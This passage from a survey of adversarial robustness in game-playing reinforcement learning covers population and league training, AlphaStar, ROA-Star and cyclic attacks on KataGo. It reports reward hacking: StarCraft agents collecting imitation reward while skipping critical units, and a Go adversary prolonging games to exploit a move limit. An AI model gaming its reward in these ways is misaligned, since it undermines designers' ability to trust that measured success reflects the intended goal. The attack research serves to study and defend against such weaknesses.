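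The *Laser Tag* experiments used populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. Larger populations generally delayed the attack, though the results were noisy and the gains shrank as the populations grew. An adversary needed almost twice as many steps to get ahead of a victim trained with 80 opponents as it did to get ahead of a self-play victim.

In *Simple Push*, training against 2, 4, 8 or 16 opponents made no clear difference, so two were enough. Against adversaries trained for 25 million steps, population-trained aggressors scored about as well as self-play aggressors did against their normal opponents. Adversaries trained for 50 million steps gained a small advantage.

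Czempin and Gleave suggest that *Simple Push* has only a few broad strategies, while *Laser Tag* allows more variation in the details. They also mention a less encouraging possibility, that even slightly more varied practice teaches an agent to ignore the added signals. In that case, the success of two opponents reflects the weakness the researchers added more than it reflects games in general.

One result in *Laser Tag* counts against training with populations. Adversaries that kept training eventually outscored population-trained victims on average. Against self-play victims, the average adversary got worse after about 20 million steps, so by the end of the experiment the self-play victims were doing better against their adversaries than the population-trained victims were.

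The attacker's decline later in training is weaker evidence for self-play than it seems. It does not protect the victim, because an attacker can save its best version and stop training. Czempin and Gleave think training an adversary against a self-play victim may just be less stable. Self-play also produced victims of widely varying robustness, and a designer who trained only one would not know whether it was robust.

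### What 80 opponents cost

Each opponent trained for 25 million steps, as long as the main agent, so a population of 80 added 2 billion steps. The average number of steps the attacker needed rose from less than 15 million to a little under twice that, an increase of less than 15 million. The defense therefore took more than 130 extra training steps for each extra step the attacker needed. In *Simple Push*, two opponents added only 50 million steps.

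Czempin and Gleave believe the extra computation is often tolerable. A company that lets people use a policy only through its own servers can limit how many steps an attacker gets. Defenders also often have far more computing power than attackers, and a population may stop attackers with few resources even if it would not stop a government. An agent that has stopped improving usually gains nothing from more self-play, so training with a population is a good use of spare computing power.

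In *Laser Tag*, the argument about limited access holds for only a narrow range of limits. An attacker given 20 million steps beats the average self-play victim but not the average victim trained against 80 opponents. With 5 million steps, both victims would usually survive, and with 40 million, the population-trained victim would probably lose too. The argument about spare computing power is plausible, but Czempin and Gleave did not give self-play the same 2 billion steps to test it.

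Researchers don't yet know how quickly the required computation grows in larger games. If the number of opponents has to grow with the number of possible situations, the method will soon become impractical, since each opponent also takes longer to train in a complex game. Czempin and Gleave think the number of opponents may depend more on how many broad strategies a game has, and even a visually complicated video game can have few. They also suggest that PSRO might give similar protection with less computation.

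### Disturbances in place of opponents

Training against a population can also help a robot whose task has no opponent. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) wanted simulated robots to keep working when their bodies or surroundings differed from those in training. They trained each robot against adversaries that altered its movements by adding their own actions to the robot's, up to a fixed strength. Each adversary received the negative of the robot's reward.

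They explain the value of a population with a robot that is learning to walk east while an adversary creates wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean into it and may fall when the wind stops. An adversary that picks a new direction at random every moment helps little more, because the robot learns that the gusts cancel out. With several adversaries, one can blow steadily from the north in one trial and another from the south in the next, so the robot has to learn to walk carefully whichever it meets.

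Vinitsky and colleagues tested the idea on three standard simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah and a four-legged ant. Training against a population of adversaries made all three more robust, which training against a single adversary did not consistently do. The population-trained robots also coped better with changes to their weight and to friction, which none of the adversaries could produce. They did about as well as robots trained by domain randomisation, in which a designer picks properties that might vary and randomises them during training.

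The study also claims robustness to new adversaries, but these came only from other training runs, which is a milder test than the one in *Laser Tag*.

The benefits levelled off at fairly small population sizes, as Vinitsky's group had predicted from how they divided the training. At the start of each trial, the program picks one adversary at random, and only that adversary learns from the trial. With 10 adversaries, each gets about a tenth of the practice a single one would get. A larger population therefore adds variety without adding simulated steps, but each member is less well trained.

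Czempin and Gleave avoided this problem by giving every opponent a full share of training, which is why the total amount of training rose so steeply. They also point out that small disturbances probably allow fewer distinct strategies than a two-player game does, so a few adversaries may already cover most of them.

### Better rankings, similar weaknesses

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play*, tested populations only by playing the finished agents against one another. They compared training methods in a volleyball game and in sumo between simulated ants. Agents from a plain population of five beat self-play agents in 56% of volleyball games and 53% of sumo matches. Each figure comes from 200 games, so the sumo result could easily be due to chance.

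Jiang's group did better by giving the five agents different attitudes to risk. During training, a setting between 0 and 1 controlled how heavily an agent weighed results that were better than it expected against those that were worse. At 0.5 they counted equally, while at 0.1 a bad surprise counted nine times as much as a good one. Cautious ants spread their legs and held their ground, and bold ones kept attacking. Agents that did badly copied a better agent's network and risk setting, and the program then changed the copied setting slightly at random.

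The best agent from this population beat self-play in 64% of volleyball games and 67% of sumo matches. It beat PSRO in only 53% of games in each sport, but one PSRO training run took 34 hours, compared with about 12 for the other methods. The results suggest that varied opponents help an agent beat ordinary rivals. The tests included no new adversaries, so they don't show whether the agent is harder to exploit.

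*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) measured both kinds of strength in the video game *Street Fighter II*. The agents saw only the screen, and both sides played the same character, Ryu. The researchers first trained a policy against the game's hardest built-in opponent, then used it as the starting point for five methods of training two agents together.

They ranked the results with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. To estimate exploitability, they froze the highest-rated policy from each method and trained an adversary against it until the adversary stopped improving. If neither side has an advantage, an adversary should win about 50% of rounds against a policy with no weaknesses. In each pair of figures below, the first is for the agent on the left of the screen and the second is for the agent on the right.

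| Training | Million steps | Elo rating | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Two current agents | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two current agents, one learning faster | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

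Among the training methods, league training and PSRO produced the highest-rated agents. Based on the ratings, the league's best left-hand agent should win about 95% of rounds against the right-hand agent from the method that needed the least computation, which trained two current agents against each other. But the game's built-in opponent, rated 1395 on the left and 1541 on the right, was rated higher than every agent in the table except the league's left-hand one.

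Li and colleagues conclude that league training and PSRO can make policies more robust. Both lower the adversary's win rate compared with training only against the built-in opponent, but so does the method that used the fewest steps, which keeps no population and trains only the two current agents. Averaged over the two sides, the adversary won 94% of rounds against the league agents and 93.5% against the two current agents, although the league used about 14 times as many steps. With only three runs per method, and results that varied by up to five percentage points, the study cannot distinguish most of these methods by exploitability.

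The agents defended themselves sensibly when attacked, but human players could still beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying in a defensive stance and timing low kicks well.

Some of the weakness may come from the reward. Agents learned poorly from wins and losses alone, so the group used a shaped reward that also counts damage. Ding's *Reinforcement Learning* gives the formula:

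reward = α × [λ × damage dealt − damage taken + bonus for winning or penalty for losing]

Here α only scales the reward, and λ sets how aggressive the agent becomes. In *Street Fighter II*, λ is 3. If both fighters lose 10 points of health in an exchange, each receives 3 × 10 − 10 = 20 points before scaling, even though neither has come closer to winning. The game the agents train on is therefore no longer zero-sum. The formula still gives the stronger fighter the higher expected reward, but it may make both fighters more reckless than a player who cares only about winning, and more varied opponents would not change that.

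### Tuning the attacker to the defence

To compare policies fairly, Li and colleagues recommend attacking all of them with the same learning algorithm and settings. This can still be unfair, because Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* that an attacker that works well against one policy often does not work well against others.

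One study tested robots against adversaries that tamper, within fixed limits, with what the robot observes. It trained one type of adversary with 432 settings against each of six defences, then picked the strongest 5% for each defence, about 22 settings. The six lists had little in common. A policy can therefore look robust because the tester used settings that happened to suit a different defence. These adversaries are not opponents in a shared game, so the finding may not carry over fully to *Laser Tag* or *Street Fighter II*. But adversaries in those games also have to learn, and there is no obvious reason why one group of settings should suit every policy they attack.

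Average scores can also hide severe failures. In one comparison by Andam and colleagues, the policy with the best mean and median scores across the 432 attacks failed catastrophically against some of them, while another policy had no such failures. On Half-Cheetah, the defence that scored highest in normal conditions fell from 5,666 to −89 under the strongest attack. Andam's own method started lower, at 4,781, but never fell below 4,111.

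They recommend reporting the lowest score, or the average over the worst few percent of attacks. The ranking can change with the number of attacks included. On a two-legged walking robot, Andam's method was best over the worst 1% or 2% of attacks, but an older method scored higher when the average included more attacks. For *Laser Tag*, the same reasoning would mean judging each victim by the strongest adversary it met at any point, instead of the average adversary after 50 million steps.

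Thorough testing takes a lot of computation. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 adversaries of three types against each policy, and testing the six defences took about 8,292 hours of processor time for each kind of robot. They also tried a smaller search on one defence, using between 7 and 56 randomly chosen settings. It never found a stronger attack than the full search, but it came closer as the number of settings grew.

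## StarCraft II: training against a league

In league training, the agent that will eventually face people practises against attackers while it is still learning. DeepMind used this method for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019).

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, raise armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each plays one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, each chosen from roughly 10²⁶ possibilities. Many strategies counter one another in cycles. According to DeepMind's own account, *AlphaStar* (2019), even fictitious self-play failed to produce strong agents.

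### Main agents and exploiters

Every agent in the league starts as a copy of a network trained to imitate human play in 971,000 recorded games. Reinforcement learning then trains twelve agents at once, four for each race: a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters. The three types differ in which opponents they play, when they add a frozen copy of themselves to the league, and when they restart from the imitation network.

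| Agent | Opponents | Adds a copy | Starts again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | every 2 billion steps | never |
| Main exploiter | current main agents, or their older copies in some games if it wins less than 20% of the time | after beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | after every copy |
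| League exploiter | all past players | after beating the whole league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | with a 25% chance after each copy |

At AlphaStar's training speed, 2 billion steps took about 11 hours. By the end the league held almost 900 players.

DeepMind compares the exploiters to friends who help a player train by exposing flaws in their game. A main exploiter only has to beat the main agents, so it can succeed with a trick that would fail against other opponents. A league exploiter looks for a strategy that no agent in the league can beat. Resetting the exploiters to the imitation network keeps them from settling into one style.

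The exploiters turned out to be specialists. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles in the league that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that involved only main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

### Choosing opponents by how hard they are to beat

An agent that picks opponents at random from hundreds of past players wastes many games on easy ones, which provide only a weak learning signal, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes. AlphaStar therefore uses prioritised fictitious self-play, in which the chance of meeting an opponent B depends on how often the agent already wins:

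chance of meeting B = (1 − win rate against B)ᵖ ÷ the sum of the same expression over all candidates

The exponent p sets how strongly the rule favours difficult opponents. If p is 2 and the agent beats three opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games, their weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 0.90. The agent then plays about 1%, 28% and 71% of its games against them. An opponent it always beats has a weight of zero, so the agent never plays it.

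This rule can also waste games, because an agent learns little from opponents far above its level. Main exploiters and struggling main agents therefore use a second weight, win rate × (1 − win rate), which favours opponents of about equal strength.

| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Random choice | Weight (1 − win rate)² | Weight win rate × (1 − win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
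| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The first rule matters most when opponents that usually beat the agent are rare. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games against each of 99 past players but only 20% against one exploiter. Choosing opponents uniformly at random gives the exploiter 1% of the games, while the first rule with p = 2 gives it 39%. Vinyals and colleagues describe the rule as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result instead of the average one, but that worst result is measured only against players already in the league.

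### What the exploiters added

To see what each part contributed, the team trained versions of AlphaStar with some parts removed, using less compute than the full run. These versions played only Protoss against Protoss on one map and trained for 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of a main agent's training in the full run. Unless a test required otherwise, the league contained only main agents, which split their games equally between self-play and the prioritised rule. The ratings below are Elo points against a fixed set of test agents. On this scale, a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in Elite bot scores 603.

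The main agent's rating was 1540 when the league contained only main agents. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. Relative population performance, the expected win rate of one league against another when each fields its players in equilibrium proportions, rose from 6% to 35% to 62% across the same three setups. A league can field its exploiters under this second measure, but only the main agents went on to play people.

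The test agents included 20 early league exploiters from the full run, so practice against league exploiters may have been unusually good preparation for the test. The experiment also doesn't show whether extra training for the main agents would have helped as much as the exploiters did. *TStarBot-X*, which describes a smaller StarCraft II league built by the Chinese company Tencent, conjectures that the same number of fictitious self-play games could replace games against league exploiters with little loss. Tencent's team did not use league exploiters.

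A separate comparison used no exploiters and changed only how the main agents chose their opponents. Besides the rating, it measured each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Test rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Past players, chosen at random | 1143 | about 70% |
| Past players, prioritised | 1273 | about 70% |
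| Current agents only | 1519 | 46% |
| Half current agents, half prioritised past players | 1540 | 71% |

The self-play agent typically lost more than half its games to some earlier version of itself. The ratings alone gave little reason to keep old opponents, since self-play was only 21 points behind the mixture. Playing only past versions prevented the forgetting but made learning much slower.

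### Where the variety came from

An exploiter has to find an unusual strategy before the main agent can learn to counter it. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries air units, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training pushes it back to ground units.

AlphaStar gets past this obstacle by copying people. Another of the cheaper experiments added the uses of human games one at a time:

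| Use of human games | Test rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting away from the imitation network | 1400 |
| The same, with strategies sampled from human games | 1540 |

Without human games, the agent did worse than the built-in Very Easy bot, which scored 418. Longer training might have helped, but the size of the difference suggests that human data contributed more than the exploiters did. An agent that started from the imitation network and trained further scored only 84 points higher than imitation alone. Keeping the agent close to human play throughout training helped more, because it stopped the agent from abandoning strategies that were harder to improve.

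Tencent had a similar experience. The team first reproduced AlphaStar's league setup for Zerg-against-Zerg games, using one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Within five days, the whole league was building mainly five types of unit, all available early in the game. In an earlier attempt with a different network, which ran for more than 20 days, the league was hardly more varied. All these agents also started by imitating human games, so a varied starting point wasn't enough to keep the league varied.

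*TStarBot-X* attributes part of the problem to scale, since AlphaStar's league processed training data about 50 times as fast as Tencent's. At Tencent's speed, an exploiter would have needed more than ten days to complete one of AlphaStar's training periods, and exploiters with shorter periods were too weak to challenge the main agent.

The team solved this by adding more human strategy to the league. They trained six more imitation networks, each on human games that featured a particular unit or plan, and started specialised exploiters from them. Other exploiters continued training from earlier ones that still sometimes beat the main agent. Hand-written rules also steered the main agent towards a few important decisions, such as preparing anti-air units after seeing signs of an enemy air force. The new league used a much wider range of units.

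Tencent's team examined AlphaStar's public games and found that AlphaStar's Zerg agent had used only four types of unit against other Zerg players. Either exploration is difficult in this match-up, or good play there doesn't need much variety.

Strong exploiters can also distort the behaviour of the agent they are meant to improve. For a time, Tencent's main agent built anti-air defences whenever it saw an opponent wall off its base, even if it had seen no aircraft. One exploiter in the league was winning at the time by walling off its base and quickly producing flying units, and the main agent had generalised that strategy to all opponents.

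### A reward for winning and rewards for imitation

AlphaStar's basic reward comes from the game's result and is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The main agents also receive shaped rewards for following human strategies. The program picks a human game and records its build order (the first 20 units and buildings) and a list of everything that appeared later. This record is the target strategy, and the main agent earns more the closer it comes to it. For the build order, closeness is measured by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. Each of these rewards is active only a quarter of the time, and a main agent also plays some games without a target strategy.

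The designers did not have to decide how many points a captured base or a destroyed tank was worth, but they did choose which features of human play to record, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this required knowledge of StarCraft. As in *Street Fighter II*, the shaped rewards also make the training game no longer strictly zero-sum.

Imitating humans can conflict with winning. When Tencent's team kept the imitation rewards on all the time, its agent followed human openings more closely but improved much more slowly.

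AlphaStar's imitation reward is also open to reward hacking. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that agents given an unusual strategy tended to collect reward by building its common military units while skipping the critical ones. Their replacement rewards only the correct items before the first mistake, and training also pushes the agent towards the item it missed. In tests on six unusual strategies, exploiters trained with AlphaStar's reward never correctly built the last item on the list, while those trained with the new version did so 50% to 80% of the time once they had completed everything before it.

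### The cost and the public test

Each of the twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, for a total of 16,896 TPU-days. The matches themselves ran on about 50,000 processor cores. Nine of the agents were exploiters, so about three quarters of the TPU time was spent on agents that DeepMind never intended to enter in the public test.

That test took place on Battle.net, the game's official online matchmaking service, with limits on how fast AlphaStar could act and how much it could see at once. The final agents played 30 games with each race. They reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three and on average placed above 99.8% of ranked players. The imitation networks had placed above 84% before any reinforcement learning.

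These games show that AlphaStar was strong against ordinary opponents it had never met. Those opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar, and Scientific American reported that DeepMind switched accounts regularly so that players would not recognise it. Vinyals and colleagues state that the test did not directly measure how far people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

An earlier version of AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch, each by five games to none in December 2018. In those matches too, the players could not apply what they learned from one game to the next, because DeepMind used a different agent for every game. The Escapist observed that players often spotted a weakness but never met the same agent again. Komincz said he could still see some weaknesses in the 2019 version.

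Some of AlphaStar's weaknesses appear in the public games. Huang's group found that Grandmaster players easily beat it with a cannon rush, an early attack in which a Protoss player builds defensive towers next to the enemy's base. DeepMind's team had trained separate test agents to play 17 hand-picked strategies, including a cannon rush, and the main agents did steadily better against this group as training went on. Improving against agents that played a strategy therefore did not guarantee that AlphaStar could withstand people who used it. Tencent's team noticed another case, in which a human's worker hid just out of sight, AlphaStar ignored it, and the human won with an early attack.

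The three roles alone do not make an agent hard to exploit. Li and colleagues also trained *Street Fighter II* agents in a league with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters per side, and those agents lost 94% of rounds to new adversaries. That league was much smaller than AlphaStar's, though, and nobody has published the same test on AlphaStar itself.

Opponents can learn to beat a strong agent by playing it repeatedly, as happened in competitive *Pokémon*. The best agent in *VGC-Bench* (2025), trained on human games and then through fictitious play, won some games against a player who had qualified for the world championships. But strong players adapted and beat it after enough games in a row. New adversaries, which also started from a network that imitated people, reached a win rate of about 100% against it after 3 million steps.

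### ROA-Star and repeated games against professionals

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, tried to make the exploiters more effective. DeepMind's team had taken the decline in the main exploiters' results during training as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. Huang's group saw a similar decline when it rebuilt AlphaStar, but concluded that the exploiters were missing weaknesses that still existed, because they had to search the whole game without guidance.

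The new system, ROA-Star, therefore gives most exploiters a specific strategy from a set of 193 taken from human games. Half the time, an exploiter starts from the imitation network and gets a strategy that the main agent rarely carries out properly, to find gaps in what the main agent has learned. In another 30% of cases, it starts from the current main agent and trains with one of that agent's most successful strategies until it finds weaknesses in how the main agent controls its units. In the remaining 20%, exploiters train as they do in AlphaStar.

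ROA-Star also has a second network that estimates what the opponent is building out of sight. Every 30 seconds, the agent earns a reward if this estimate has become more accurate, which encourages it to send units to scout. In one test, one of the opponents used a Protoss attack with fast ground units, which AlphaStar's method beat 22% of the time. With the estimates and the scouting reward, the win rate rose to 52%.

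Huang's group trained ROA-Star and their own copy of AlphaStar for ten days on the same hardware, then tested both main agents against every player from the two leagues. ROA-Star's lowest win rate against any player was 44%, while the AlphaStar copy's was 1%. ROA-Star had already trained against many of those players, so the comparison favours it, and the copy had far less training than the original AlphaStar. But the copy won 70% of its games on average, and the average alone would not have shown that it almost never beat one of the players.

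ROA-Star's full run trained four agents for 50 days, each on 64 GPUs and 4,600 CPU cores, for a total of 12,800 GPU-days. Huang's group describes this as orders of magnitude less than AlphaStar used. The main agent trained for a little under a quarter as many steps as one of AlphaStar's main agents, and the whole league trained for about a thirteenth as many as AlphaStar's league. ROA-Star also learned only Protoss against Protoss, on one map.

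ROA-Star's test against humans was more demanding. Three professionals each played 20 games, in two sets of ten a week apart, and could watch replays and change their plans between games. Huang's group encouraged them to look for weaknesses and offered extra pay for wins, which two accepted. ROA-Star beat Cyan 12–8 and drew 10–10 with both Jieshi and MacSed. It also won three of five games against herO, then the second-ranked Protoss professional.

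ROA-Star led all three players early on, but its win rate fell as they learned. Huang's group stresses that none of them found a strategy that always beat it. However, Jieshi and MacSed both recovered from early deficits to tie their matches, so each must have won more than half of the later games. Twenty games were too few to show where the decline would have stopped.

An earlier agent, StarCraft Commander, used about a tenth of AlphaStar's computation and beat top professionals at a live event, according to *SCC* (2021). But it had no limit on how fast it could act, so its results are hard to compare with AlphaStar's or ROA-Star's.

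### Smaller leagues and a game that needed none

Newer systems have borrowed parts of the league while using less compute. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a single racing agent, which races its own past versions 75% of the time and otherwise one of 20 fixed policies. Four of these learned only to set fast laps and ignore other racers. The other sixteen came from different stages in the training of four agents that had learned together. No exploiters train alongside the main agent, so the pool needs no further training, but it also cannot adapt to new weaknesses in the main agent.

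In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) tested prioritised fictitious self-play without exploiters in a simple fighting game. It beat the three other methods they tried in direct matches. But when they trained new adversaries against the finished agents, its agents were not significantly harder to exploit than those from two ordinary policy gradient methods. They tuned the methods only lightly and make no firm claim about which is best.

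Playing past copies also gave the agents almost no practice against one special attack, because almost none of them learned to use it. The attack requires a player to hold a button for 15 consecutive steps and then release it while moving, which happens about 0.001% of the time in random play.

Recent StarCraft projects have also turned to language models, with lighter tests. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) ranks language models through short series against one another and games against built-in bots. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives language models an hour to write a program that plays the original StarCraft. The best predictor of a model's score was how much it practised against the seven strongest available bots. This fits the idea behind prioritised opponents, although stronger models may simply be more likely to choose difficult practice.

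*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) presents the clearest case against the need for a league. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand across a mostly hidden grid and try to capture each other's base. The agent trained only against its current self and used no human games. Its only reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training took seven days on four GPUs, or 28 GPU-days.

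The agent won 189 games and lost 67 against the player the community regards as the best ever, and won 32 and lost 18 against the other top-rated human. It also won 22 of 23 games against an earlier bot whose training had needed human games, shaped rewards and a population of three. A connection failure caused the one loss.

Two simple techniques partly replaced human data and old opponents. Training began with the two bases only a few steps apart, so that even random play sometimes captured one, and moved them further apart as the agent improved. The version that played people used a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand updates. Straka's group thinks this average retains ways of handling opponents that the latest version no longer meets. After the early stages of training, the averaged network was stronger than the latest version by a mean of 65 Elo points.

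Shaped rewards still helped at first. In smaller experiments, agents trained with them led agents trained without them by 150 Elo points after one day and by 90 after two. The group expects the gap to keep shrinking with more training.

Generals.io is a much simpler game than StarCraft II. A player has at most 4,761 possible actions per turn, compared with about 10²⁶ per step in StarCraft II, and an agent can discover the important plans without human demonstrations. The agent's 256 games against the top player are a longer test of repeated play than AlphaStar or ROA-Star faced, but the evaluation included no adversary trained specifically to beat it.

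## Go: nine rounds of attack and defence

Researchers have trained adversaries against Go programs far stronger than any human player, and the adversaries have usually won. Weak play in general can't explain these losses, given the programs' strength against ordinary opponents. Neither can a vague reward, because the rules of Go define exactly who wins.

Most of this work concerns KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. Its neural network takes a board position and estimates the probability of each possible next move and the chance of winning. It learns to make both estimates through self-play.

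### A ring that looks safe

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo misjudges groups that form a ring. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website of the researchers who discovered the weakness, describes the cyclic attack. The adversary forms a small group, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, usually by capturing the small group inside, but its network still rates the position as safe. The adversary eventually fills the last liberty and captures the ring.

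In 2023 a team led by Tony Wang reported that its cyclic adversary won 97% of games against the strongest KataGo network of the time. The adversary loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle as in rock-paper-scissors. The attack also worked against several other strong Go programs, including Leela Zero and Tencent's FineArt.

Wang's team trained the adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. This took about 2,223 GPU-days, or a tenth of the compute used to train KataGo. (A GPU-day is one day's work for a V100, an older Nvidia chip.) The adversary looks ahead before each move and uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It therefore needs more access than the adversaries in simulated sports did, because it must run KataGo's network on any position, though it has no access to the network's weights.

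KataGo also looks ahead. On each "visit", its search follows a promising line of play to a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the search uses the result to update its estimates of the moves that led there. More visits usually mean stronger play. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, Wang's adversary won all 1,000 of its games when KataGo played without search. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 72% when KataGo used ten million.

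### Practice from prepared positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began to patch the weakness in December 2022. The training run started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions based on the cyclic attack, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more examples. The new networks defended well against Wang's adversary.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this defence would also stop adversaries that kept learning. After they trained an adversary descended from Wang's against KataGo's December 2023 network, the adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. In February 2024 Wu added positions from this adversary to KataGo's training, and the adversary's win rate against the May 2024 network fell to 3%.

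The researchers then returned to the same starting point and trained another adversary against the May 2024 network. This took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the 41,511 used to train the victim. The new adversary built a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. Each patch had protected KataGo from the attack it was based on, but not from the next variation.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, reproduced several of the attacks without computer help during the game. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network with one type of ring, but only three with the larger type, even though KataGo used eight times as many visits in those games.

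The researchers also found the "gift attack", which does not use a ring. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no apparent reason, then needs to capture one back. The superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, blocks the recapture, and the adversary revives a seemingly dead group. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change with the superko rule. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research, Wu said that the rule almost never affects the best move and that the same shape is usually harmless in real games. Wu's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from the harmless cases.

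The gift adversary's training also came close to reward hacking. KataGo's training normally stops a game after 1,600 moves and scores the board as it stands. To save time, the researchers lowered this limit to 900 moves for full-size boards. The adversary learned to prolong games until they hit the limit, and the researchers worried that it would win games it would have lost had play continued. Counting games that hit the limit as losses cut their share from 59% to 22%, and scoring them below even the heaviest normal defeat cut it to zero. The rules of Go define who wins a finished game, but they do not cover games that a training program cuts short.

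### Alternating attack and defence

The second defence, iterated adversarial training, automatically repeats the cycle of attack and defence. Tseng and colleagues started with the undefended 2022 network and Wang's adversary. In each round, they first trained the victim until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving. The victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. They then froze the victim and trained the adversary to beat it, giving the victim little search at first and more as the adversary improved.

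| Round | Victim's training (GPU-days) | Adversary's training (GPU-days) | Most visits the victim used while the adversary trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

The victim quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and the final victim also beat all the earlier ones. But the ninth adversary, which no victim had trained against, won 42% of games even when the final victim used 65,536 visits.

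All nine adversaries used rings. The second placed a very large group inside the ring, the fourth to sixth used small ones, and the ninth used a tiny diamond shape. A person who can defend against one of these attacks can almost certainly defend against all of them, but the victim had to learn each variation.

The defence also made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go. The final victim was still clearly superhuman, but it lost 66% of its games against the 2022 network it had started from when both used 4,096 visits.

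The group then trained a new adversary from an early version of Wang's, saved before it had discovered the cyclic attack. The new adversary never played the victims from the first eight rounds, but it still ended up building rings and won 81% of games against the final victim at 512 visits. Its training used less than 5% as much compute as the victim's, or about 6% if the victim's total excludes the adversaries it practised on.

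### Why more search stops some attacks

The same new adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The table shows how other adversaries fared as their victims searched more. A dash means Tseng and colleagues' main results give no figure.

| Victim | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 network | Cyclic, descended from Wang's | – | 65% | 27% |
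| May 2024 network | Cyclic, with a larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| Final victim after nine rounds | Ninth in the series | – | 59% | 42% |
| Final victim after nine rounds | New, from an early version of Wang's | 81% | 4% | – |
| Final victim after nine rounds | New, from Wang's finished adversary | 91% | 5% | – |

Search can correct a mistaken evaluation if it reaches a position where the mistake becomes obvious. With 4,096 visits, the victim examines eight times as many positions before each move as it does with 512. In a typical win for the new adversary, the victim makes its last mistake one move before it loses the ring, when it connects two of its own stones instead of capturing one of several exposed enemy stones. Because the loss follows so soon, a somewhat larger search has a good chance of finding it.

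In other cyclic attacks, the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture. Each extra move multiplies the number of possible continuations, and the search concentrates on those the network rates highly. If the network rates the ring as safe throughout, the search spends few visits on the line in which the ring is captured. The gift attack is easier to correct because the damage appears within two or three moves, and the attack's success rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits.

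This does not fully explain why some adversaries keep winning against deeper search. No adversary in the table trained against a victim with more than 1,024 visits, yet three still won often at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the three may have benefited from more training or a better starting point, but one adversary that failed had a similar starting point to one that succeeded.

The weaker adversaries normally searched more than their victims, using 600 visits against 512, but this doesn't fully explain their wins. With only 64 visits, the two new adversaries and the gift adversary still won between 55% and 91% of games, and without any search they won between 13% and 29%.

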